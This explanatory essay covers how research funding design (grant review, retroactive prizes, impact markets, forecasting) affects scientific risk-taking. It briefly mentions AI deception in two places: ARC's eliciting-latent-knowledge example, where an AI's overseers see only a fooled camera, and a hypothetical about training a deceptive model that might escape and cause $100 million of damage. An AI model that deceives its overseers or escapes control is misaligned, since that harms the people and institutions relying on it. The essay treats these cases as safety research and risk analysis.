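Hale had to choose a project before she could write an application or a case study, and her choice probably depended partly on what she expected others to reward. Two models of that choice seem to contradict each other. Gross and Bergstrom found in 2021 that ex post review encourages riskier research than ex ante review. But in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (2024), they found that rewarding researchers for their results pushes them towards safe work.

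### Whose beliefs count

In the 2021 model, an experiment is valuable because it changes what scientists believe. Its expected value is a sum over all the possible outcomes:

value of experiment = Σ (probability of outcome) × (value of the shift in beliefs it causes)

Which research each design encourages depends on whose probabilities and whose beliefs go into the formula. A researcher who wants to publish uses her own probabilities but has to shift her peers' beliefs. When she applies for a grant, the reviewers use their own probabilities, and they may ask how much the result would teach them personally or the whole field.

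Gross and Bergstrom illustrate this with an experiment that would settle whether there is life on Mars. Suppose 70% of the field is convinced there is none, and the other 30% is equally convinced there is. Each person who turns out to be wrong values the result at 1, and everyone else values it at 0.

| Who values the experiment | Reasoning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher who cares only about her own learning | She is sure she already knows the answer | 0 |
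| A researcher who wants to publish and is sure there is no life | She expects to surprise 30% of her peers | 0.3 |
| A researcher who wants to publish and is sure there is life | She expects to surprise 70% of her peers | 0.7 |
| Reviewers who care about their own learning | Each is sure of the answer | 0 |
| Reviewers who care about the field's learning | 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.42 |

The researcher who believes in Martian life has the most to gain from ex post review. She expects to prove most of the field wrong, and if she does, referees will value the result at 0.7. A grant panel would value the same experiment at 0.42 at most, and it would assign the same value if the proposer expected to find nothing.

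A researcher could tell the panel how confident she is in her experiment, but a less confident researcher could say the same. After the experiment, she doesn't need to persuade anyone that she was confident, because they can see the result.

The effect is just as clear when people are less certain. If the model uses the Brier score to value a shift in belief, a conclusive experiment is worth the squared difference between the probability that peers gave the claim and its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). Suppose Hale is 90% sure that brief heating destroys the films in water pipes, while everyone else gives it a 10% chance. She could test that claim, or a second claim that everyone, including her, gives a 50% chance.

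Heating, valued by Hale: 0.9 × 0.9² + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.73

Heating, valued by reviewers: 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09

Second claim, valued by either: 0.5 × 0.5² + 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.25

Hale should test heating if she expects people to judge her results, but she should propose the second claim if she needs a grant first. Under ex post review, she would prefer to test heating even if she thought it would probably fail, as long as she gave it more than a 30% chance of success.

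This holds even if Hale is wrong. If 10% is the better estimate, testing heating will earn her only 0.09 on average, less than the second claim would have. Ex post review lets researchers bet on beliefs that their peers don't share, and science benefits only if those beliefs are accurate enough.

Researchers also do best with claims that their peers doubt but haven't ruled out. Real experiments are rarely conclusive, and peers who think a question is settled will dismiss a surprising result as a fluke. Suppose the evidence favours Hale's claim by 20 to 1. Peers who gave it a 10% chance should now give it 69%, but peers who gave it one chance in a thousand should move only to about 2%.

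The Mars example also shows that ex ante review can favour different projects depending on what reviewers think they are judging. Suppose some reviewers value an experiment by how much they would learn themselves, and others by how much the field would learn. If everyone in the field gave life on Mars a 30% chance, both groups would value the experiment at 0.21. If instead 30% of the field were certain that there is life and 70% were certain that there isn't, the average belief would be the same, but the value would fall to 0 for the first group and double to 0.42 for the second. Gross and Bergstrom proved that, for conclusive experiments, disagreement always lowers the first value and raises the second. In their experience, funders often don't tell reviewers which question to answer. A funder that wants to resolve controversies should therefore ask reviewers how much the field would learn,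 and could bring them together to find out where they disagree.

### When nobody can see how hard she worked

In the 2024 model, a researcher chooses how much risk to take and how hard to work, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Effort is unpleasant for her, but taking risks is not in itself. A project either fails, leaving nothing to publish, or produces a result with some scientific value. Riskier projects are more likely to fail, but their successes are more valuable on average.

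The scientific community gives researchers jobs, money and prestige, but sees only the results of their research. It chooses a scale of rewards that makes its members as well off as possible, within a budget that grows with the value of their discoveries. Researchers don't mind scientific risk but dislike risks to their livelihoods.

In the main numerical example, the chance of a publishable result is effort × (1 − risk), and publishable results have an average value equal to the risk. The average value of a project is therefore

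effort × risk × (1 − risk)

This is greatest at full effort and a risk of 0.5, where it equals 0.25. A researcher who makes those choices will fail half the time. But so will a colleague who puts half the effort into a project with no risk, and the community can't tell the two apart. If it paid them both as much as researchers who succeed, nobody would have a reason to work. Paying more for success gives people a reason to work but also penalises them for taking risks.

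The community can offset this by paying more for important results than for minor ones. In the example, a researcher who gets the same reward for any publication will choose a risk of zero. If the reward is proportional to the value of the result, she will choose a risk of one third. That is still too cautious, because she dislikes uncertainty. She values a coin flip between nothing and £100,000 the same as a certain £25,000. She will choose a risk of 0.5 if the reward is proportional to the square of the value, so that a discovery twice as valuable earns four times as much.

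Such steep rewards would be best for science, but most researchers would be worse off because many would work hard and get almost nothing. The community therefore prefers a more equal scale, under which the average value of a project is 0.203, about 19% below the maximum.

All of this happens because the scientific community can't see how hard researchers work. Gross and Bergstrom show that if effort were visible, the community could reward everyone who did the agreed work equally, whatever they found, and researchers would take the right amount of risk without the community having to observe that risk too. This may matter to a small funder, which can visit its grantees and read their notebooks, while a community of thousands mostly sees publications.

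The model makes important simplifications, treating all researchers as alike and giving each a single project, whereas a real researcher can run a safe project alongside a bold one. The proof that researchers take too little risk covers only the case in which effort affects the chance of a publishable result but not its value. Gross and Bergstrom found a similar answer in a second numerical example, where effort affected both, but could not prove it in general.

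### Why both results can hold

"Risk" means something different in each model. In the first, a project is risky if it depends on a belief most peers reject. In the second, it is risky if it may leave the researcher with nothing to show. Hale's heating test is risky only in the first sense, because she is 90% sure it will work. A new pipe coating might be risky only in the second sense, if everyone agreed that it had a 10% chance of working and would be extremely valuable if it did.

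Rewards given after the research is done suit the heating test, but a grant may suit the coating better because it pays Hale's costs, and perhaps her salary, whether or not the coating works.

The first model compares ex post review with ex ante review. The second compares rewards for results with what would be best for science, so it doesn't imply that judging proposals would lead to bolder work. Ex post review could encourage more unpopular ideas than ex ante review does and still leave researchers too cautious.

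Gross and Bergstrom make a similar connection in discussing Registered Reports, in which a journal agrees to publish a study before anyone knows the results. This protects researchers if they find nothing, but they first have to persuade their peers that the study is worth doing, which is harder for an unpopular idea.

In practice, a grant protects a researcher only until she needs the next one, because many funders ask applicants what their earlier grants produced, even in programmes for risky research. A failed coating could count against Hale even though the reviewers knew it would probably fail.

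### What happened to risky grants

NIH grant renewals are a good place to look for a penalty on scientific risk-taking, because reviewers see both the results of the last grant and a proposal for the next. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 periods of funding between 1980 and 2015, of which 45% led to a renewal. They used the papers each grant produced to measure risk in four ways, and adjusted for factors such as the researcher's age, past funding and institution.

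| Measure of risk | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth compared with the safest tenth |
|---|---|
| Large gap between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 percentage points lower |
| Later papers cite the work but not the research it built on | 11.1 points lower |
| The researcher moved to topics that were new to her | 6.9 points lower |
| The topics differed from those of similar NIH grantees | 4.0 points lower |

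Novel grants, meaning those that combined topics no one had combined until recently, were more likely to be renewed, by about as much as risky grants were less likely to be. Reviewers may like new ideas as long as the ideas seem likely to work.

The study can't show which of the two models is right, because a reviewer might object to either the earlier results or the new proposal. One finding does suggest that past results matter. Researchers who changed topic had lower renewal rates even when their original proposals had departed from their earlier work, so the penalty wasn't just for abandoning an agreed plan.

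These are correlations, and some researchers may not have applied for renewal. The sample also leaves out projects that never won funding or that published nothing, so Azoulay and Greenblatt think the true penalty may be larger.

It is harder to say whether the penalty was too large, because some risky projects are bad ideas that a sensible funder would reject. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that NIH penalized risk too heavily, partly because, among renewed grants, patents were more likely to cite the risky ones than the safe ones. This held for all four measures, but the result for the first reversed after they adjusted for how productive the original grant had been.

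The argument is weaker than it looks. If risky proposals vary more in quality, those that pass review will be better on average even if all proposals are held to the same standard. The other evidence is that, on most measures, the penalty was larger for newcomers and in newer fields, where reviewers know least about what might succeed and have the most to learn from trying.

Experiments with reviewers suggest something similar. In *Peer review*, Gallo and Schmaling (2022) gave 605 experienced reviewers written summaries of invented proposals. Each reviewer scored one summary with no weaknesses and another in which the method, the lead researcher or both looked riskier. The risks predicted the scores more strongly than the strengths did. But the risky summaries described weaknesses, which a careful reviewer should mark down, so the experiment doesn't show that reviewers reject bold ideas with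 sound plans.

Funders may add to the caution by averaging reviewers' scores. An application with two top marks and one terrible mark can lose to one that all three reviewers find quite good. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked biomedical researchers to choose between projects with different sets of scores. The researchers tended to prefer projects on which reviewers disagreed, and this preference was stronger among those who knew the subject best. Carson and colleagues estimate that accounting for this preference would change the decision for 10% of projects near NIH's cut-off. A funder could therefore make ex ante review less cautious just by changing how it combines scores.

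### Money without a project proposal

Funders can also avoid reviewers' caution by choosing researchers rather than projects. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a US charity, funds biomedical scientists for long periods, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared the institute's investigators with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants, which have shorter review cycles and more definite goals. The investigators produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate and were more likely to explore new subjects.

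This fits the 2024 model, in which researchers take more risks when failure does not threaten their livelihoods. But the institute's funding also differs from an NIH grant in length, freedom and prestige, so one can't tell which of these caused the effect. The institute may also have recognised promise that the researchers' earlier records did not show. The blog Nintil suggests the effect may be too large to be true, and expresses doubt that a scheme for a narrow elite would work as well for everyone else.

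A committee awards the Dutch Spinoza Prize to scientists for their past work. Scientists can't apply for it, and winners spend the money on research without submitting a plan. *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation* (Franssen, Scholten and colleagues, 2018) studied four Dutch research groups and compared three of these prizes, worth €1.5 million each, with five project grants worth between €1.25 million and €2.9 million each. All five grants let researchers propose any topic, so the main difference from the prizes was that someone had to approve a proposal.

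The grants mostly paid for doctoral students and junior researchers to work on ideas that already looked promising. The projects included some risky work but did not depend on its success. One geoscientist said that the breakthrough behind her proposal had come from an accidental finding, and that the grant paid for developing it.

The prizewinners spent their money in more unusual ways. One used it for an encyclopedia of European culture with about 500 contributors, because she didn't think a team of doctoral students would suit the work. Another hired a geneticist to bring in skills her geoscience group lacked. She could hardly have won a project grant for this, since she had no record in genetics and could not have supervised students in it. The third, a mathematician, spent about half her prize hiring a colleague who was good at building up an institute.

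This is good evidence that project proposals restrict even very successful researchers, but eight cases are too few to measure how large the effect is. Franssen and colleagues also found it difficult to compare risk between the two groups. They studied what people did after winning the prize, so we can't tell from their study whether the hope of winning had made anyone bolder.

Having to write a proposal can also improve a project. Another mathematician in the study had a grant application rejected, then spent a year working out whether her method would succeed. She applied again with much better evidence and won. She objected to funders praising risk for its own sake, and asked why an applicant wouldn't try harder to show that an idea would work. In terms of the 2021 model, she had changed the reviewers' beliefs before the main experiment. She could do this only because she was able to do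 the early work without the grant.

Researchers say that funding rules affect their choices. Fast Grants, a private programme for Covid-19 research, asked its recipients what they would do with steady, unrestricted funding at their current level. According to Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), 78% said they would change their research "a lot". Gross and Bergstrom cite the same survey and add that 44% said they would pursue hypotheses that others consider unlikely.

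Only 81 recipients took part, and the question was hypothetical. It also combined freedom from reviewers with a secure income, so the answers are consistent with both models. Fast Grants was itself an ex ante scheme. According to a16z's *What we learned doing Fast Grants*, it made its first awards within 48 hours, let teams spend the money on any Covid-19 research, and asked for little more than open publication and a monthly one-paragraph update. So a funder can assess proposals in advance without holding researchers to a detailed plan.

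### When the prize is for benefit to society

Both models concern scientific value, and so does nearly all of this evidence, apart from the patents.

The 2021 argument still applies to social benefit if the value of accurate beliefs is replaced with the value of better decisions, as Gross and Bergstrom do in an appendix. Suppose heating its pipes costs a hospital £10,000 a year and prevents £40,000 of harm if it works. The hospital should heat them if the chance of success is above 25%. A hospital that puts the chance at 10% does nothing, so proof that heating works would be worth £30,000 a year. Hale, who is 90% sure, expects her experiment to be worth £27,000 per hospital, while reviewers who share the hospitals' doubts expect £3,000. Ex post rewards would again encourage her to act on her own judgement.

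But a large shift in belief can now be worth nothing. If hospitals already gave heating a 30% chance of working, they would already be using it, and evidence that raised the chance to 90% would make no difference to their patients, though it could still make a good scientific paper. The importance of the topic also matters more. Gross and Bergstrom point out that a credible antiviral drug for Covid-19 may deserve a test even if everyone agrees that it will probably fail. A panel can recognise that kind of value in advance, so ex ante review doesn't rule out every project that is unlikely to succeed.

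The problem of hidden effort gets worse, because when a project brings no benefit to society, Hale may have been bold or idle, or she may have made an excellent discovery that no hospital adopted. If her research has a 50% chance of working and hospitals have a 20% chance of using it, she will have nothing to show 90% of the time, however hard she works. A prize would have to be very large to make up for that, and she would still be taking a big risk with her career. She might reasonably prefer a project for a partner who has already promised to use the results.

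The REF spreads this risk because it rewards universities and does not count their failures. Suppose a department has ten researchers and needs one case study. If they all choose safe projects, it can be sure of a 3* case. If each instead chooses a project with a 10% chance of a 4* impact, the department has a 65% chance of at least one success. Because 4* work earns four times as much as 3* work, the risky strategy earns 2.6 times as much on average. But each researcher who follows it has at least a 90% chance of having no impact to report. The university therefore has a reason to encourage risky projects, but its staff will choose them only if the university also protects the careers of those who fail.

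Rewarding only successes has a further disadvantage when research can do harm. Suppose a project has an even chance of doing £10 million of good or £20 million of damage. On average it costs society £5 million. But if a funder pays £1 million for success and charges nothing for damage, the researcher expects to gain £500,000. A panel that assessed the project beforehand could refuse to fund it. A funder that pays afterwards would have to announce in advance that it won't reward reckless projects that happen to succeed.

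## Paying after the result: delay, cost and who finances the work

Eight years passed between Dr Hale's grant application and her university's case study. During that time, someone had to pay for her laboratory, her doctoral students and her own salary. A funder that pays only for results must leave those costs to someone else, and they grow the longer the results take.

### How long the wait is

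For the 2014 REF, universities could claim benefits that occurred between January 2008 and July 2013, based on research published since 1993. Digital Science's *Publication patterns in research underpinning impact in REF2014* (2016) covers 36,244 of the publications cited in the case studies. These were more recent than expected from earlier studies of how long research takes to reach users. In science and engineering, the earliest publication in a case study was about equally likely to come from any eligible year, while in the social sciences and humanities it was more often recent.

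If the earliest publications in science and engineering were spread evenly from 1993 to 2013, their average date was 2003. The middle of the period for benefits was late 2010, so the typical gap between publication and benefit was roughly seven or eight years. The delay from the start of the grant was longer, because it also includes the time taken to do the research and publish it.

This estimate is crude. Some of the benefits had begun before 2008, which would make the true gap shorter. But the rules excluded benefits from research done before 1993, and benefits that hadn't arrived by 2013 could not appear. Universities also had trouble documenting old events because nobody had kept records, so they may have preferred recent research whose users they could still find.

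### What the paperwork costs

Manville, Morgan Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Preparing impact submissions for REF 2014*, asked a sample of universities what the impact part of the exercise had cost them. Scaling up the answers from 20 of them gave an estimate of about £55 million for the whole country. The median case study cost £7,360 and took 30 days of staff time. The academics who wrote the case studies estimated their own time at only eight days, probably because they left out training and the work of central staff. The median cost per case study was £4,983 at large universities, those with 100 or more case studies, and £8,630 at the rest.

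Some of this money went on polishing the case studies. Staff described rewriting some of them more than ten times and taking one through 30 versions. In an Australian trial of a similar exercise, with no funding at stake and little time to prepare, the median case study took three days.

Costs in 2021 could have been higher or lower than in 2014. Training made up about a third of the labour costs in 2014, and universities presumably needed less of it the second time. But impact counted for more of the grade in 2021, which gave them a reason to spend more on each case.

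Most grant proposals are rejected, so the total work done for each funded project is much greater than the work of writing one proposal. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies estimating that one proposal takes 25 to 50 days to write. At success rates of 10% to 25%, that is 100 to 500 days of work for every funded project. An Australian study estimated that applicants bore 85% of the total cost, while reviewing accounted for 10% and administration for 5%. These figures rely mainly on researchers' own estimates of their time, which may be inaccurate.

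| Scheme | Costs included | Cost per pound or euro distributed |
|---|---|---|
| REF 2014, impact only | Universities' preparation, but not the panels' work | 3.4p |
| REF 2014, whole exercise | Universities' preparation, but not the panels' work | 1.5p |
| UK research councils | Administration, on an old estimate that may be too high now | About 10p |
| Horizon 2020, an EU research programme | Grant writing | 30 to 50 cents |

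The first three rows come from Manville and colleagues, and the last comes from an evaluation that Schweiger and colleagues cite. The table doesn't show that demonstrating impact costs less than predicting it, although the REF looks far cheaper, because the figures for the research councils and Horizon 2020 cover whole grant schemes and the impact statement was a small part of a proposal.

Suppose an impact statement took two days to write and one application in four succeeded. Applicants would then spend eight days on impact statements for each funded project. At about £250 a day, the rate implied by the REF figures, that is £2,000, or half a penny per pound on a £400,000 grant. On these assumptions, predicting impact cost about a seventh as much per pound as demonstrating it, though a fuller comparison would add reviewers' time to the cost of predicting and panels' time to the cost of demonstrating.

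The REF is cheap mainly because a few case studies help to decide several years of funding for a whole department. A funder that paid for small projects one at a time would lose that advantage. If it required a REF-quality case study before each £50,000 payment, the £7,360 cost of the case study would be about 15% of the payment.

In *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, Gross and Bergstrom (2019) showed with a model that competition itself increases the time researchers spend on proposals. They cite a survey in which academics at leading US universities spent 19% of their available research time preparing proposals. In the model, applicants decide how much research time to give up for a better chance of a grant. Stronger proposals take longer to write, but a good idea reduces the time needed.

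Suppose reviewers judge perfectly, and the weakest project to win funding is worth £100,000 to science. The researcher who proposed it will have given up £100,000 of research to write the proposal, after allowing for anything she learned from writing it. If she could have won with less effort, someone with a slightly weaker project would have found it worthwhile to match her. Researchers with better projects can reach the same standard with less work, so science still gains from funding them. But if a grant also brings a promotion that the weakest winner values at £25,000, she will give up £125,000 of research to get it, and science loses £25,000 on her project.

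The waste gets worse as grants become scarcer. When a funder can support only a few of many proposals, the research that applicants give up to write proposals can be worth about as much as the research the funder pays for. Gross and Bergstrom suggest two remedies. One is a lottery among all proposals above a certain standard, so that applicants have no reason to improve a proposal beyond that standard. The other is to fund researchers for past successes, so that they compete for money by doing research. The 30 drafts of one case study suggest that some of the waste would return if funders rewarded past successes, because people also compete over how to describe a success.

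### Who pays before the result

Suppose a project costs $200,000 and has a 20% chance of success, and a funder will pay only if it succeeds. Whoever finances the work loses everything four times out of five. To break even on average, they need a payment of at least

$200,000 / 0.20 = $1 million

They also have to wait. If they want a return of 20% a year and the result takes two years, the payment must be at least

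$200,000 × 1.20² / 0.20 = $1.44 million

With an eight-year wait like Hale's, the same calculation gives $4.3 million. All these figures double if backers think there is only a 50% chance that the funder will still exist, remember its promise and like the result.

A funder that gave ordinary grants to five such projects would also spend $1 million for each success, so the $1 million isn't wasteful in itself. The extra $440,000 pays someone else to carry the risk and wait for the money. A funder should pay it only if it gets something in return, such as better choices of project. For example, if only one in ten of the funder's own grants succeeded, each success would cost it $2 million, and paying $1.44 million would be cheaper.

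The REF avoids the financing problem because universities don't need REF money to start a project. They already have block grants based on earlier results, as well as fees and project grants. Hale's work on water pipes had a grant from the beginning, so she didn't have to borrow against her case study. An independent researcher or a new charity usually has no such funding.

Impact certificates are meant to help people without reserves fund their work before any retroactive payment arrives. A founder divides the claim to a project's future retroactive payment into shares and sells some of them to investors, whose money pays for the work. If a funder later decides the project did some good, it buys the shares, and the investors make a profit or a loss depending on the price. Proposals by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network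 Ethereum, inspired the best-documented trials.

### Eighteen small projects

In March 2023 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, ran a trial with Manifold Markets, a company where people bet on future events with play money. They promised to spend at least $20,000 on successful projects related to forecasting. Another donor then offered $20,000 more if enough projects turned out well. The aim, according to *Impact market mini grants update* (2023), was for investors instead of foundations to predict which projects would succeed and bear the losses from those that failed.

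Founders set the lowest valuation they would accept, and investors bid for shares. Only wealthy investors who met a legal test could take part. They put $33,220 into 18 projects, and the founders then had about six months to do the work. Five judges, including Alexander, valued each result, and the buyers paid the median valuation.

Alexander reported in *Impact market mini grants results* (2023) that the judges valued the 18 projects at a total of $21,125, and that only one had made money for its investors. He and Austin Chen of Manifold thought this was too harsh on two projects they liked, so they raised their offers for those two. This brought the total to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three, but the total was still less than investors had put in. Founders who had kept shares in two of the profitable projects received about $4,300 of the $31,125, so the investors as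 a group lost at least 19%.

The most profitable project was a course on rational thinking at the University of Maryland. One investor had bought all the shares in it for $300. The teacher had expected ten students, but about 60 came, and the judges valued the result at $7,500. The investor made 25 times his money. The teacher was due nothing because he or she had kept no shares.

The largest investment, $8,000, went to a plan to subsidise betting on an existing prediction market. The plan worked, but the judges couldn't see why anyone needed it. This is weak evidence against investors' judgement in general, because most of the $8,000 came from a relative of the founder. Investors put about $25,000 into the other projects.

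Investors also missed a good project. The founder of the *Base Rate Times*, a website that presents forecasts in the style of a newspaper, valued it at $20,000, and nobody bought shares at that price. He built it anyway, and the judges valued it at $6,000. An ordinary grant could have covered his costs.

Two of the valuations still depended heavily on forecasts. In his first attempt at valuing the Maryland course, Alexander reasoned roughly that over three years it might produce nine committed members of the movement he was trying to support, about half of whom would have joined anyway. One of the rest might give a tenth of a lifetime's income to charity and another might have a useful career, each worth $100,000. He thought this calculation was probably too generous, and the judges settled on a much lower figure, but they were still predicting what the students would do with their lives.

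The second case was a project in India, led by Devansh Mehta, to set up an impact market for investigative journalism. It was unfinished after six months. One judge valued it at $50,000 because it might eventually be worth millions, but the other four gave low figures, so the median was $1,000. Alexander admitted that the judges had resorted to prediction and had shown their usual suspicion of strange and ambitious ideas. He offered Mehta and his main investor a choice between $1,000 immediately and up to $10,000 later if the project succeeded.

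A buyer who waits longer before paying has less to forecast, but investors then want more money because theirs is tied up for longer. If they require a return of 20% a year, moving the payment from year two to year eight roughly triples the price of a success. A buyer who waited to see how the Maryland students' careers turned out could wait decades.

Alexander gave the trial four out of ten. It proved that people would create, buy and sell certificates, but it involved too little money and too few buyers to show whether investors could choose projects better than a grantmaker. Eighteen projects with a budget of $40,000 at most could hardly have attracted people looking for a profit.

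### A buyer who forgot

Alexander's next grants round, in 2024, included a larger market. He let rejected applicants offer shares in their projects, and more than 50 projects took part. Five possible buyers said they would consider paying for successful projects. They included the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which both support work on AI safety. For legal reasons, investors could not take profits in cash and could only direct them to other charities.

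Alexander also proposed a rule for prices. A buyer that would have given $20,000 to a conference it thought had a 50% chance of going well should pay $40,000 for it after it had gone well. This is the break-even formula without any return for waiting. An investor who agreed with the buyer about the odds would expect no profit, but one who was better at spotting good projects could make one.

Alexander found the rule hard to apply when the time came. In *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds* (2025), he called the promise to judge finished projects by the standard for new ones "meaningless/underspecified", because the evaluators would know how the projects had turned out. He considered just asking them what each result was worth. He also considered disguising finished projects as new proposals, but had trouble seeing how the disguise would work.

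In *Apply for an ACX grant 2025* (2025), he admitted that he had also forgotten about the certificates and their investors until Chen reminded him the month before, and he told the investors to request payment through a form. He had pledged to consider certificates on an equal footing with new proposals. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants.

Alexander had warned investors that the buyers might not pay, so he hadn't cheated anyone. But investors fund a project only if they expect someone to buy the result a year or more later, and a busy blogger might not. A foundation could be a more reliable buyer by signing a contract that sets aside the money and names the date and the judges.

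In the same 2025 round, Alexander planned to replace some grants with agreements that would give the programme a claim to shares in any grantee that became a company. Private investors or customers determine what such a company is worth, so the claim doesn't depend on anyone's promise to reward good works. This arrangement is of little use for research that nobody can sell.

### Early money for alignment research

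Manifund, the charity that grew out of Manifold to run these markets, has lost some of its enthusiasm for them. Its retrospective, *What happened to impact markets* (2026), reports that nobody signed up for a session on the subject at a conference attended by several well-known supporters of the idea. Manifund still regards impact markets as the best known way to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale, but has concluded that they are not worth the trouble on a small scale. Few people have the skills of a good early investor, and organising them is expensive. Manifund recommends that founders set up ordinary companies where they can, since the law on dividing up shares and profits already exists.

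Manifund has been calculating what early donors would have earned if such a market had existed. *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) uses Timaeus, a group that studies how AI models develop during training, as an example. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including $143,000 through Manifund. In 2026 it merged into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. Manifund credits Timaeus with a fifth of that, or $32 million, which is 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023. At that rate, the $143,000 given through Manifund would have become $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on all grants of this kind.

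Nobody received this 53-fold return, and the one-fifth share of credit is a guess. If Timaeus deserved only 2% of the credit, the return would have been about fivefold. Manifund also chose an example that it thinks may be the best AI safety grant of 2023 by this measure, so it is weak evidence about the average early grant. The most serious problem is that a large grant in 2026 shows what Coefficient Giving expected from Resolution, not that any AI system has become safer. An investor who made money this way would have been good at predicting a bigger funder's decisions.

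That skill could still be useful. Charities lose time when each donor waits for another to pay, and the founder of Timaeus said the early money let the group start months sooner. Readers of Manifund's post discussed a simpler way to encourage early donations. If a small funder gives a charity $50,000 and a large one later gives it $500,000, then $50,000 of the second grant goes back to the small funder, which can spend it again. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already does something similar. The small funder doesn't wait long and nobody needs to trade shares, but repayment depends on whether the large funder likes the project, not on whether the research turns out to be useful.

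### Prizes for alignment ideas

A prize is the simplest form of retroactive funding, because the entrants finance themselves. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, held a contest on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even if it learned in training to say what people find convincing. In ARC's example, an AI guards a diamond, and a thief tricks the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. The AI may know that the diamond is gone, but its human overseers see only the camera image.

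ARC offered up to $50,000 for a promising method and received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and gave 24 other entrants $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The judges tried to think of a situation in which each method would fail, and a proposal did well if such a situation was hard to find or if the proposal raised a new difficulty.

Entrants to ARC's contest had to wait only weeks for a decision, so they didn't need investors. ARC could decide that quickly because it was judging ideas, not testing whether they made a real AI system more honest. The contest was ex post in that ARC paid for thinking people had already done, but the judges still had to predict whether the ideas would prove useful. A prize for a method already shown to work in real systems would avoid this prediction, but few people could afford to work towards it for years without pay.

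Prizes also take up the time of people who lose. Divided among all 197 proposals, ARC's money came to about $1,400 each. If entrants' time was worth $200 a day, and the ideas and practice had no further value, the money covered their time only if the average proposal took less than about seven days. Schweiger and colleagues describe a much worse case, a private call for computer science projects in which two of 1,090 applicants won, sharing $120,000. Preparing the applications would have cost more than the prizes were worth if the average application cost more than about $110.

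### Gambles that happen to pay off

Paying only for successes can make harmful research profitable, as in the earlier example of a project with an even chance of doing good or damage. The same can happen when the damage is unlikely but severe. Suppose a team wants to train a deceptive AI model in order to study it. There is a 95% chance that the research goes well and is worth $2 million to society, and a 5% chance that the model escapes and causes $100 million of damage. On average, the project is worth

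0.95 × $2 million − 0.05 × $100 million = −$3.1 million

Nobody should do it. But if the work costs $200,000 and a funder pays $1 million for a success, investors expect to make $750,000.

The danger is also hard to see afterwards. In 95 cases out of 100, the buyer will see a useful paper and a model that never escaped. Even a team that did ten such projects would have a 60% chance of all of them going well, which would give it an excellent record.

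Neither grantees nor investors in impact markets pay for the damage a project causes, but a grantmaker reads the proposal first and can refuse it. In an impact market, a project can go ahead if one investor believes that one future buyer will want the result, even if 99 out of 100 buyers think the research is reckless.

One proposed remedy is for buyers to pay for the value a project could have been expected to have before anyone knew the result. The deceptive model had an expected value of −$3.1 million, so buyers would pay nothing for it, even if it succeeded. Investors who foresaw this would not finance it. The remedy works as long as every important buyer follows the rule and investors believe the buyers will.

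It is less clear how much buyers should pay for a safe project. The earlier example cost $200,000 and had a 20% chance of success, so if success were worth $2 million, its expected value would be $400,000. If buyers pay $400,000 only when the project succeeds, investors can expect $80,000 on average and won't finance it. If buyers pay $400,000 whatever happens, nobody has a reason to make the project succeed, and the payment is a late grant. Buyers could follow Alexander's rule and divide the $400,000 by the 20% chance, paying $2 million for a success, but they would need to know what the chance was.

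Buyers may also disagree with investors about a project's initial chance of success. Suppose an investor correctly estimated a 20% chance, but the buyer would have estimated only 2%. By the buyer's estimate, the project was worth $40,000 beforehand and should never have gone ahead, so a strict buyer would pay nothing. That would punish the investor for knowing more than the buyer, which is the skill the market is supposed to reward. If the buyer instead accepts the success as proof that the investor was right, it will also reward people who were merely lucky, because one result isn't enough to distinguish luck from skill.

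So the remedy brings forecasting back, at least when it sets the price. Buyers would need less forecasting if they used the remedy only to exclude dangerous projects and priced the others on their results. Researchers would not have to promise benefits, and the people judging the danger would have no stake in the payment. The judges should record their judgement before the work starts, because if the model did not escape, hindsight bias would make an escape seem less likely afterwards.

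Judging the danger would still be difficult. Studying the deceptive model would have been worthwhile if its chance of escape were 1% but not if it were 5%, since the break-even point is just under 2%. A panel would have to tell these two risks apart for a kind of accident that has rarely or never happened, and it would get little feedback on whether its estimates were accurate.

A funder could leave the problem to insurers by buying results only from teams insured against the damage their work might cause. An insurer that put the risk at 5% would charge at least $5 million to cover $100 million in damage, and the investors would drop the project. But no insurer has enough money to cover the worst accidents that alignment researchers worry about. For research that could cause one, a funder would still need someone to assess the danger before the work began.

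## Funders who check their own predictions and past grants

Some philanthropic funders ask their staff to write down probabilities when they recommend a grant, then check later what happened. A funder can use these records to find out how well each person assesses projects in advance. Applicants can still mislead the staff, but they don't supply the probabilities.

### What staff predict

Coefficient Giving started doing this in early 2016 under its former name, according to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*. The staff member who investigates a grant writes an internal case for it, which has an optional section for predictions. Each prediction needs a probability, a statement that will turn out true or false, and a date. If a foundation had used such a form for Dr Hale's grant in 2018, it might look like this, with the last column added later:

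| Confidence | Prediction | By | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Hale holds a workshop for two water companies | End of 2021 | True |
| 70% | She publishes at least three papers on bacterial films | End of 2021 | True |
| 60% | We will want to renew the grant | End of 2021 | False |
| 20% | A water company changes how it treats its pipes because of her findings | End of 2023 | False |

These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.125, much better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. But none of them was about hospitals, so the staff member would have a good record on a grant whose main benefit he never foresaw.

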